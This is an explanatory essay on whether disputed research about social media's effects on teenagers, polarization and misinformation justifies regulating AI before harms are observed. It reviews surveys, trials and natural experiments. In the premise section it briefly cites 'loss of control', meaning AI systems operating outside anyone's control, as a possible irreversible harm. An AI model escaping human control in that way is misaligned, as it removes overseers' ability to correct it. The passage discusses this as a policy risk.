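# Disputed evidence on social media harms and the case for regulating AI before harm is observed

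## The argument from social media to AI, and the terms it uses

Since 2023, legislators, researchers and campaigners, many of them in the United States, have argued that governments waited too long to regulate social media and should therefore regulate artificial intelligence (AI) before its harms appear. "AI" in this debate mostly refers to general-purpose AI, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and the models behind them. These systems can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, operate computers.

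Researchers have studied social media for more than fifteen years and still disagree about how much harm it has done, so anyone who draws a lesson from it for AI has to say which lesson. Legislators may have ignored plain harm, or the evidence may never have become clear enough to force a decision. In the second case, a government that waits for such evidence on AI may wait a very long time.

### How social media became the precedent

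Social media became a mass technology within about a decade. YouTube launched in 2005. Facebook began as a network for students and opened in 2006 to anyone who was at least 13 and had an email address, according to the Tribune-Review editorial *AI regulation learns from social media mistakes* (2026). Instagram followed in 2010, and by late 2012 Facebook alone had a billion monthly users. The editorial describes the change as coming "inch-by-inch". Such gradual change is hard to study because no clear point separates before from after.

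Three alleged harms of social media remain in dispute. The first is that the platforms make teenagers more depressed, anxious or dissatisfied with their lives. The second is that they polarize politics, by pushing people's opinions further apart or making them dislike the other side more. The third is that they lead people to believe falsehoods they would not otherwise have believed. Researchers agree that bullying, partisan abuse and false stories exist online, but they dispute how much the platforms add to what would have happened without them.

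The comparison with AI took hold after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank sceptical of the comparison. ITIF summarises the complaint as being that the federal government did not do "enough" while social media was young, and the quotation marks are its own. On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee held the first in a series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Durbin adds that the committee had taken almost two decades to turn its attention to the abuse of children on social media. Gizmodo, in *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*, reported that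 Senator Cory Booker also faulted his colleagues over misinformation and harmful content.

The phrase "too late" covers two different complaints. Senator Richard Blumenthal's was that legislators had warnings and ignored them. At a hearing that July, he described the mistake as a decision "to delay and disregard the danger" (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). The other complaint is that by the time anyone tried to regulate the companies, they had grown too large and too useful to change. A former employee of Twitter and Meta made it in Fortune (2025), and so did Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of AI companies. Kak was arguing against a proposal to stop American states from passing AI laws for up to ten years. Blumenthal had moved towards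 this second complaint by September 2023, when his office quoted him as saying that AI would be even harder to contain than social media once the horse had left the barn.

Congress is still struggling to legislate on social media. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but never received a vote in the House, according to Wake Up To Politics, a newsletter on American government. Some of the same effort has since gone into AI bills. Semafor described one, backed by Senator Chris Murphy among others, that would impose age restrictions and criminal penalties on companies whose AI products have sexual interactions with minors or steer them towards self-harm.

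The senators' list of harms differs from the researchers' list. In May 2023, Blumenthal spoke of predators and the exploitation of children. These are crimes with identifiable victims, so no statistical study is needed to show that they happen. Researchers do need such studies to determine whether and how ordinary use affects an ordinary teenager, and whether social media affects polarization and false belief.

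### What counts as evidence of harm

Four terms from research methods recur throughout the dispute. A household question can illustrate all of them: does coffee in the evening shorten sleep?

Observational evidence is data on what happens when nobody has assigned who is exposed to a suspected cause. Suppose a researcher asks a thousand people how much coffee they drink after dinner and how long they sleep, and finds that the coffee drinkers sleep less. This finding cannot by itself show that coffee is the cause. Working late may lead people both to drink more coffee and to sleep less, or poor sleep may lead people to drink coffee because they are tired.

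A randomized trial removes both problems. The researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each volunteer gets ordinary or decaffeinated coffee. Late workers and bad sleepers end up in both groups, so apart from the coffee, the groups differ only by chance. However, a two-week trial cannot show the effects of ten years of coffee. The comparison also understates the effect if the coffee drinkers stay up and keep housemates in the decaffeinated group awake. Researchers call this spillover, meaning that one person's exposure changes another person's outcome.

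A natural experiment is a study that uses an outside event as if it had assigned exposure by chance. If a supplier mistakenly delivers decaffeinated coffee to half the floors of an office building for a month, for example, a researcher can compare the floors as if a coin toss had decided which ones got it. Facebook's early spread from one college to the next offered an event of this kind. The weak point is always the assumption that the event worked like chance. If the mistaken delivery went only to the floors where the night shift works, the comparison is worth little.

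Each of these studies yields an effect size, the difference between the exposed and unexposed groups. Researchers usually divide that difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary:

effect size = (average of the exposed group − average of the unexposed group) ÷ SD

Suppose people who don't drink coffee in the evening sleep seven hours on average, with a standard deviation (SD) of one hour, and people who do sleep twelve minutes less on average. The effect size is then −0.2 SD. If sleep follows a bell curve, about 58 in 100 people in the group without coffee sleep longer than the average coffee drinker. If there were no effect, it would be 50 in 100. Many surveys instead report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. With two groups of equal size, 0.2 SD corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 in magnitude, which means coffee accounts for roughly 1 percent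 of the variation in sleep.

Whether that effect is small depends on how it is distributed. An average loss of twelve minutes could mean that everyone loses twelve minutes, or that one person in five loses an hour and the rest lose nothing. A doctor or a legislator might treat these two cases very differently.

A harm is "observed" once it has happened and data tie it to the technology. Regulation is reactive if it waits until then and anticipatory if it applies earlier. For example, a town that builds a crossing at a school gate after a car has hit a child there is acting reactively, while a town that requires a crossing at every new school is acting in anticipation. The second town still has evidence, because it knows what happened at other schools. Much of the argument over AI is about what could provide comparable evidence.

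### The evidence dilemma

The term "evidence dilemma" describes the position of a legislator who must decide before the data arrive. It comes from a series of reports that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, with advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the capabilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers therefore face drawbacks whether they act early or wait.

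They say that acting early risks producing rules that are ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful, and that a poor rule could become entrenched and stay in force after its faults are clear. They also say that waiting leaves society without adequate safeguards against harms that may be serious. The 2025 edition had put this second risk more strongly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, quotes that edition's warning that waiting might "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities, and the risks that come with them, leapt suddenly.

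Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because scientists do not understand AI systems well enough to predict or reliably test their behaviour, and because developers hold information that outsiders lack. They say it is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest. Robust data already exist for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but the evidence for others consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

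The report makes no policy recommendations, and its statement of the dilemma does not favour early action over waiting. Someone who fears bad rules more than slow ones can accept that statement in full, so a case for early rules needs further premises.

### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction from the speeches and reports above. No single author has set out the whole of it in this form.

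1. More than fifteen years of observation have not settled how much harm social media does.
2. The causes of that failure also apply to AI.
3. Some AI harms would be seen only once, or too late for anyone to correct course.
4. Waiting is itself a choice with costs, and those costs can exceed the costs of acting early.
5. Something other than observed harm can guide rules.

Conclusion: lawmakers should not make AI rules wait for observed harm.

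Premise 1 is an empirical claim about the state of a research field, but whether a question is "settled" also depends on the standard of proof, and scientists, juries and legislatures may apply different ones. The premise would be false if the studies established either that the harm is serious or that it is negligible. In the first case, observation would have detected the harm, however slowly, and in the second, the legislators who waited would have been right to do so.

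Premise 2 is also empirical, and partly a forecast. Its supporters point first to outside researchers' limited access to company data. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recounts how the platforms gave researchers access and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring public posts, in 2024. Chatbots may be even harder to study from outside, because researchers can collect public posts but only the user and the company see a private conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI generally, where developers know what data they trained on and what safety problems arose but keep much of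 this information to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years, so a finding about one generation of systems may arrive after the next generation does.

Premise 3 concerns one-off harms, which are so large or so hard to reverse that the first occurrence leaves little or no chance to learn from it. The usual candidates are an AI-assisted biological attack and a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An earlier step can also be irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall them if the model later proves dangerous. The premise is empirical, meaning it is true or false regardless of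 anyone's values, but nobody can test it by waiting to see. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts make very different predictions from the same partial evidence, with some placing such dangers decades away and others within months.

Premise 4 combines facts with values. How many people a delay would expose and what benefits a bad rule would block are factual questions. Bommasani and colleagues list possible gains in medicine, agriculture and clean technology that a badly designed rule might delay. Entrenchment is also a factual matter, and it is a risk on both sides, since ineffective laws and harmful business models can both become hard to remove. Two other questions are value judgments that no measurement can settle: how much worse it is to permit a grave harm than to forbid something harmless, and how far the people who enjoy a technology's benefits may impose its risks on others.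 The word "can" limits the premise to the claim that waiting is sometimes worse, so a particular rule would still need its own justification.

Premise 5 combines an empirical claim, that some available sign predicts harm well enough to be useful, with a value judgment about how accurate the prediction must be before a government restricts what people may build or sell. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. For AI, they propose comparison with historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They contrast this with medicine, where evidence-based policy has often given priority to randomized trials, and justify the wider definition on the grounds that AI science is immature.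 Some researchers and officials call for AI policy to rest on a narrower kind of evidence, and critics suspect that this demand is a way to postpone rules. Capability measurement, which tests what a model can do rather than what it has done in the world, is another possible way to predict harm.

The five premises support the conclusion through two independent arguments, both of which need premises 4 and 5. The first, from premises 1 and 2, is that harm may be happening but data that tie it to AI may take decades to arrive or never become conclusive. The second, from premise 3, concerns harm that has not happened. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched could therefore still favour early rules on chatbots for children because of the social media record. Early rules on models that might help to make a biological weapon could likewise appeal to a person who regards that record as a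 false alarm.

The conclusion is that lawmakers need not wait for harm before regulating AI, but it leaves the content of the rules open. A lawmaker who accepts it might require developers to report how they test their models (process regulation) or forbid the release of certain models (substantive regulation). Forbidding release is more restrictive and would need stronger support from premises 4 and 5.

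## What studies find about social media and teenagers' wellbeing

Thousands of surveys have now compared young people's social media use with their mental health, so teenagers are a good test of premise 1, the claim that long observation has not settled how much harm social media does. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), part of an annual series on life satisfaction around the world, presents both sides of this dispute. Its editors asked Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, two leading critics of the platforms, to make the case for harm, and then called for papers from other researchers.

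In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for the children and adolescents who use it. The "historical trends question" is whether its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries. They answer no to the first and yes to the second. One answer does not imply the other, because a dangerous product that few people use may not noticeably affect national statistics, and those statistics can worsen for unrelated reasons.

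Haidt and Rausch treat direct harms such as bullying and sexual extortion as a matter of product safety. They cite an internal study of more than 200,000 Instagram users, in which 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. They say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents have such experiences every year. The scientific dispute is about whether hours of ordinary use harm teenagers indirectly, by making them more depressed or anxious.

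### Surveys taken at a single moment

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a widely cited case that the association between technology use and teenagers' wellbeing is very small. They started from the problem that researchers using large surveys must choose which questions measure wellbeing, which measure technology use, and whether to adjust for family background. Many combinations are defensible, and a researcher who reports only one may unintentionally pick the one that fits the hypothesis.

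Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which runs the defensible combinations of analysis choices and reports the whole range of results. Orben's *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter that presents the work, covers 355,358 people, mostly aged 12 to 18, who answered two American surveys and one British one between 2007 and 2016. One American survey allowed 372 combinations and the other 40,966. The British Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around 2000, allowed more than 600 million, so Orben ran about 20,000 of them.

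The median standardized coefficients were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. A coefficient of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation above the mean scored an average of 0.035 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in wellbeing, which Orben thought was probably too small to justify changing policy.

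"Technology" here includes television, games and, in the British survey, simply owning a computer. The British results also depend heavily on what the analyst chooses:

| Combinations included (Millennium Cohort Study) | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Hours of social media use only | −0.056 |
| Wellbeing as the teenager reports it | −0.046 |
| Wellbeing as a parent or carer reports it | about 0 |
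| No adjustment for background | −0.068 |
| Adjustment for background | −0.005 |

The adjustment makes the largest difference. It covers household income and the mother's psychological distress, but also how close teenagers are to their parents and how they feel about school. The adjusted figure is better if trouble at home causes both low mood and long hours online. But if long hours online turn teenagers against school, adjusting for their attitudes to school removes part of a real effect. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which of these is happening.

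Haidt and Rausch object that analyses like this one combine measures that should be examined separately. They point to a reanalysis of the same surveys by the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues, who looked only at social media and internalizing symptoms (anxiety and depression). The median association was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. If read as a correlation, −0.20 corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation, ten times Orben's upper figure. Haidt and Rausch raise the same objection to a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. Its main correlation, between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing, was 0.01, but the correlations were 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

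Haidt and Rausch's own main evidence comes from the British survey that Orben used. Kelly and colleagues (2019) analysed data on 10,904 of its 14-year-olds. From that data, Haidt and Rausch calculate that girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to have clinically relevant symptoms of depression as girls who spent less than one hour. The corresponding ratio was 2.45 for girls who slept less than seven hours and 1.22 for poverty.

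The same dataset has produced both "at most 0.4 percent" and "more than double". The higher figure compares only girls at the two ends of the scale, using raw percentages with no adjustment for background. The lower figure averages over everyone and over many technologies. Neither is a miscalculation. About a quarter of the girls were in the heavy-use group, too many to dismiss as a fringe, but the raw ratio is not a measure of how much of their depression came from social media.

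The link between social media use and wellbeing also varies by country. In a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries, Helliwell and colleagues found that girls in Western Europe who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than one hour. The gap for girls elsewhere was about half as large. For boys, it was almost half a point in Western Europe and essentially zero in the other 35 countries.

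### Studies that follow the same teenagers

Researchers in a longitudinal study question the same people repeatedly, so they can see whether heavy use comes before or after low mood. Haidt and Rausch rely on a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later increases in internalizing symptoms. They also cite two analyses of a large American study of child development. One found that increases in social media use predicted later depression, and the other found that internalizing disorders did not predict later use.

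The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* that the effect runs from mental health to social media use, with young people who already have mental health problems using the platforms more often or in different ways. Haidt and Rausch reply that none of the three studies she cites supports an effect in that direction alone. One did not measure time on social media, and another found influence in both directions among girls.

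*Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), a Techdirt article by Mike Masnick, a persistent critic of Haidt, describes two larger studies that attracted attention in January 2026. The first followed more than 100,000 Australian adolescents for three years and found that moderate users fared better than both non-users and the heaviest users. In grades 10 to 12, non-users had higher odds of low wellbeing than moderate users, 3 times as high among boys and 1.79 times as high among girls.

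Anyone who treats Kelly's ratio as a measure of damage would, by the same reasoning, have to conclude from these figures that abstinence is dangerous for 17-year-old boys. It is more likely that boys of that age who don't use social media are unusual in other ways too. They may be ill, or have few friends to message. The Australian researchers warn that their findings are observational, and this warning applies equally to the results for non-users and for the heaviest users.

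In the second study, researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. Increases in social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later in girls or boys, and it made no difference whether pupils chatted or scrolled. Techdirt concludes that time on social media does not cause mental health problems "at all". The lead author, Qiqi Cheng, said only that the results do not support the idea that simply spending time on it leads to such problems. Year-to-year comparisons could miss harm that appears and fades within weeks, or harm to a minority that doesn't show up in the average. But the study is large, covers the right age group, and contradicts the claim that longitudinal research consistently points to harm. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge the result in a note and say they have asked for the data to check it.

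### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered launch as a natural experiment, matching the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. If an index of poor mental health rises by 0.10 SD at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and by 0.02 SD over the same period at a college that doesn't have it yet, the method attributes the 0.08 SD difference to Facebook. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the colleges and of events that affect all students equally. The method still assumes that the two colleges would have changed by the same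 amount without Facebook. The researchers tested this assumption by allowing colleges that got Facebook early and late to follow different steady trends, and by comparing students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

Facebook's arrival worsened the mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise of 2 percentage points, from a base of 25 percent, in the share of students with depression as measured by a standard questionnaire, and to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The effect was greatest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics already put them at higher risk of mental illness. In this group, depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose. Students who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority were affected more than others, which fits the researchers'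 explanation that Facebook encouraged students to compare their social lives unfavourably with those of their peers.

The study by Braghieri and colleagues provides some of the best causal evidence available, but it covers a different product and an older group. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook had no feed of content and no general photo sharing at the time, although the US Surgeon General cited the study in an advisory about young people and social media today. Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates cannot directly show the effects of features added later.

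Other economists have used the spread of fast internet connections in a similar way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened where broadband arrived, especially among young people and women. The studies used different measures, including survey answers in Germany, hospital diagnoses in Italy and suicide rates in the United States. Broadband changes much besides social media use, however, so its effects are hard to attribute to social media alone. In the one study they found with the opposite result, suicides fell and health improved as broadband expanded across the United States between 2000 and 2008. The researchers mostly attribute this to the stronger local economy.

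### Trials of giving up social media

In a typical randomized trial, researchers ask one group to cut down on social media or stop, while a comparison group carries on as before. Haidt and Rausch give most weight to a 2025 meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which pools 32 such trials with 5,544 participants. Cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and anxiety by 0.28 SD, and raised wellbeing by 0.22 SD. These figures leave out trials that Burnell and colleagues considered problematic. With every trial included, the effect on depression rises to 0.22 SD and the effect on anxiety falls to 0.17 SD.

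The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, with a margin of error from −0.018 to 0.197, so he could not rule out zero. Other researchers then split his studies by the length of the break from social media. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, and longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early dip to withdrawal, as with other habits. This is plausible, but the reanalysts split the studies after Ferguson had published the overall result, so they had the same freedom in choosing their analysis that worried Orben and Przybylski. A new set of longer trials, with the analysis fixed in advance, would be a fairer test.

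Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran its own trial in 2020. According to documents that emerged in a lawsuit, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by the media's existing story about the company. That objection has some force against every trial of this kind, because participants know they have given up the platform, and those who have read that it causes depression may expect to feel better and report that they do. Braghieri and colleagues list this problem among the weaknesses of earlier experiments, along with the payments that some participants received. One of those experiments, by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2020, mainly analysed people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for a month for $102.

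These trials also offer little direct evidence about 13-year-olds, the group that age limits are meant to protect. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), Haidt and Rausch's shorter version of their case, describes the participants as young adults. A trial they single out as especially important recruited 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 and limited half of them to an hour of social media a day for three weeks. Depression and anxiety fell in that half. Haidt and Rausch expect larger effects on younger teenagers, because the brain changes quickly in puberty and because a participant's friends stay online during a trial. They cite a study led by Orben in which the link between social media use and poor mental health was strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. That study makes their expectation more plausible, but it is correlational and cannot replace trials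 on younger teenagers.

### From harmed users to a national rise

In the United States, the number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to a national survey that Braghieri and colleagues cite. Haidt and Rausch concede that no experiment run today can settle what caused the rise in distress during the 2010s. They argue instead that if a product harms enough of its users, the harm must eventually show up in national figures.

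Their argument includes a calculation based on a common wellbeing questionnaire, on which British adults average about 51 points with an SD of about 7. A score below 41 suggests clinical depression, and if scores follow a bell curve, nearly 8 percent of people fall below that line. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, the effect on wellbeing in Burnell's trials, would add about 1.5 points and leave 5 percent below it. A modest average gain would therefore cut probable depression by about a third. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the most depressed people gaining as much as everyone else and on an effect from trials of a few weeks holding across a whole population.

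Haidt and Rausch also estimate that social media directly harms more than ten million American adolescents a year. This estimate better supports their claim that social media is unsafe than their claim that it caused a national rise in mental health problems. They say that benefits to some users are irrelevant to product safety, just as teenagers' enjoyment of alcohol does not make it safe. National averages, however, reflect benefits as well as harms. In a 2025 Pew survey they cite, 25 percent of teenage girls said social media hurt their mental health, while 74 percent of all teenagers said it made them feel more connected to what was happening in their friends' lives. Social media can explain a national rise only if its harms exceed both its benefits and whatever bullying or loneliness would have occurred anyway.

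Trends in young people's wellbeing also differ between countries. Haidt and Rausch note that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But in a longer series of surveys that runs to 2025, Helliwell and colleagues find that young people's wellbeing has fallen, both absolutely and relative to adults, only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand taken as a group. Teenagers elsewhere use social media in similar ways, and young people in Latin America combine heavy use with high wellbeing. Social media may be more harmful in some societies than in others, in which case something about those societies must be part of the cause.

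Braghieri and colleagues' Facebook study supplies one of the few numerical estimates. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, they calculate that Facebook's introduction could account for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among American college students over two decades. The *World Happiness Report*'s editors similarly regard heavy social media use as an important part of the explanation in some countries, though not the whole of it.

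In After Babel, Haidt and Rausch replace the historical question of what started the rise in the 2010s with a "population harm question" about whether the platforms are harming entire populations. They answer "very likely" yes. This claim is easier to defend, since the platforms could be doing widespread damage now even if they didn't start that rise.

### How official bodies read the same research

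Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz wrote chapter 4 of the *World Happiness Report* with Andrew Przybylski, who had worked with Orben on the 2019 analysis. They examined how the US Surgeon General's office, the American Psychological Association and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine turned the research into advice in 2023 and 2024. They did not try to settle whether social media is harmful.

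The three bodies cited 617 different journal articles between them, but only four were cited by all three. Of the 355 articles that were mainly about social media, only 59 had a design that could plausibly show cause and effect. Most of the 355 did not specify which platform they had studied. Some citations did not support the claim attached to them. The American Psychological Association, for example, stated that endless scrolling is especially risky for the young, but cited research on self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that reached no conclusions about social media.

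The National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, while the Surgeon General's office found too little evidence to call it "sufficiently safe". Both conclusions can be true of the same evidence, because the National Academies was looking for proof of harm and the Surgeon General's office for proof of safety. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments often have to act on incomplete information, but they object that a confident summary hides the uncertainty from the people who must decide. They also report experts' warnings that strict age limits could hurt young people who benefit from online contact.

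### What both sides accept, and where they part

Both sides accept that teenagers encounter serious abuse on social media, and that heavy users are on average somewhat more depressed and anxious than light users. Haidt and Rausch agree with their critics that correlation does not prove cause, and that it is harder to determine whether social media contributed to the rise in teenage mental illness than whether it is safe for teenagers.

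Researchers disagree about what counts as evidence that social media harms teenagers. Haidt and Rausch present seven kinds, three of which are testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from inside the companies. They compare social media to a food allergy, where reactions come quickly and often enough for sufferers to work out the cause. They find it persuasive that all seven kinds of evidence agree, even though each is imperfect. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski put more weight on whether each study supports the conclusion drawn from it. They note that teenagers are poor judges even of their own screen time, which weakens most of the surveys.

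Researchers also disagree about how much an effect of this size matters. Haidt and Rausch regard about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) as serious, because childhood maltreatment is linked to depression and anxiety with effects of 0.22 and 0.25 SD. Other contributors to the same volume compare social media with stronger influences, such as a sense of belonging at school. For girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging goes with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. Both comparisons can be correct, since an influence may be worth reducing even when another is larger.

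The sides also differ over whose wellbeing to measure. Orben's medians describe teenagers in general, whereas Haidt and Rausch are most concerned with girls who spend five hours a day or more online. In the Facebook study, the students most at risk suffered most, which supports looking beyond the average. In the international survey of 15- and 16-year-olds, a larger share of the heaviest users than of light users, especially among boys, gave their lives the lowest scores, but a larger share also gave their lives a perfect ten.

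## What studies find about polarization and misinformation

Experiments on the other two alleged harms, polarization and false belief, have been much larger than those on teenagers' wellbeing. One Facebook trial before the 2020 US presidential election had 19,857 participants, more than three times as many as all the wellbeing trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled combined. But nearly all the participants in the political experiments were American adults, and most of the experiments took place during election campaigns.

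Researchers use "polarization" in two senses. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters and politicians. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Issue polarization is the distance between the two parties' supporters on questions such as immigration or policing. One can change without the other. For example, neighbours who agree about taxes may still dislike each other for how they vote.

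Studies of misinformation need to measure exposure, belief and action separately. A person can scroll past a false story about stolen ballots without believing it, and someone who does believe it may vote as before. The number of people who saw the story is therefore a poor measure of the damage it did.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Polarization on political issues fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD), while a fall of 0.06 SD in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other) could have been due to chance.

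Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, led a far larger version in 2020, this time with researchers at Meta, published as *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users through their feeds. The final sample was 19,857 people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up. The researchers paid a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before election day, and paid the others $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups left Facebook for the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of the remaining five weeks. A parallel trial covered 15,585 Instagram users.

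The researchers measured affective polarization by combining three gaps: how much more people liked their own party's supporters than the other party's, how much more they liked its candidates, and how much smarter they thought its members were. Leaving Facebook reduced this index by 0.031 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) running from a reduction of 0.062 SD to almost zero. This reduction isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The Instagram result was nearly identical. For issue polarization, measured with eight political opinions, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

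This conflicts with the 2018 result on issues. Allcott and Gentzkow's team suggest that people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that losing Facebook makes little difference, or that the choice of issues affected the results. No study has directly tested either explanation.

The trial did find that people who left Facebook took less part in politics, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change detectably. Leaving may also have reduced the vote for Donald Trump. The estimate is equivalent to 1.3 percent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but it narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. An effect of that size could matter in a close election even if partisans dislike each other no more than before.

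Advertising on the platforms appears to have had little influence. According to a Cato Institute research brief on another 2020 study, an extra $1,000 of party spending on Facebook and Instagram gained no more than 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who changed sides.

### Changing the feed during the 2020 election

The 2020 deactivation trial was part of a larger collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that took part. The academics also had the final say over the text.

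Three of the experiments, published in 2023, changed what people saw while leaving them on the platform. One replaced the algorithm's selection with a chronological feed, newest posts first. Another reduced reshared posts, and the third reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. None of them detectably changed political attitudes, as Andrew Guess of Princeton, who led the chronological feed study, discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

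Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that people given a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Any effect of seeing more untrustworthy content could have offset the effect of seeing less uncivil content, so a null result for the feed as a whole does not show that each change is harmless.

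A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the comparison group's feed had changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. After the election on 3 November, Meta made 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes to its feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper had not reported them. Guess and colleagues had found a 40.9 percent lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during the emergency period. They concluded that the temporary measures might explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

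A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 posts on the chronological feed are untrustworthy, and therefore about 59 in every 1,000 on the algorithmic feed. If the measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, which is still 22 percent lower than on the chronological feed. The measures covered only a little over half of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller. But the correction could also be larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of election falsehoods in November may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

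Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reported the original researchers' reply. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms Facebook used at other times, and said they had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. They maintained that their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

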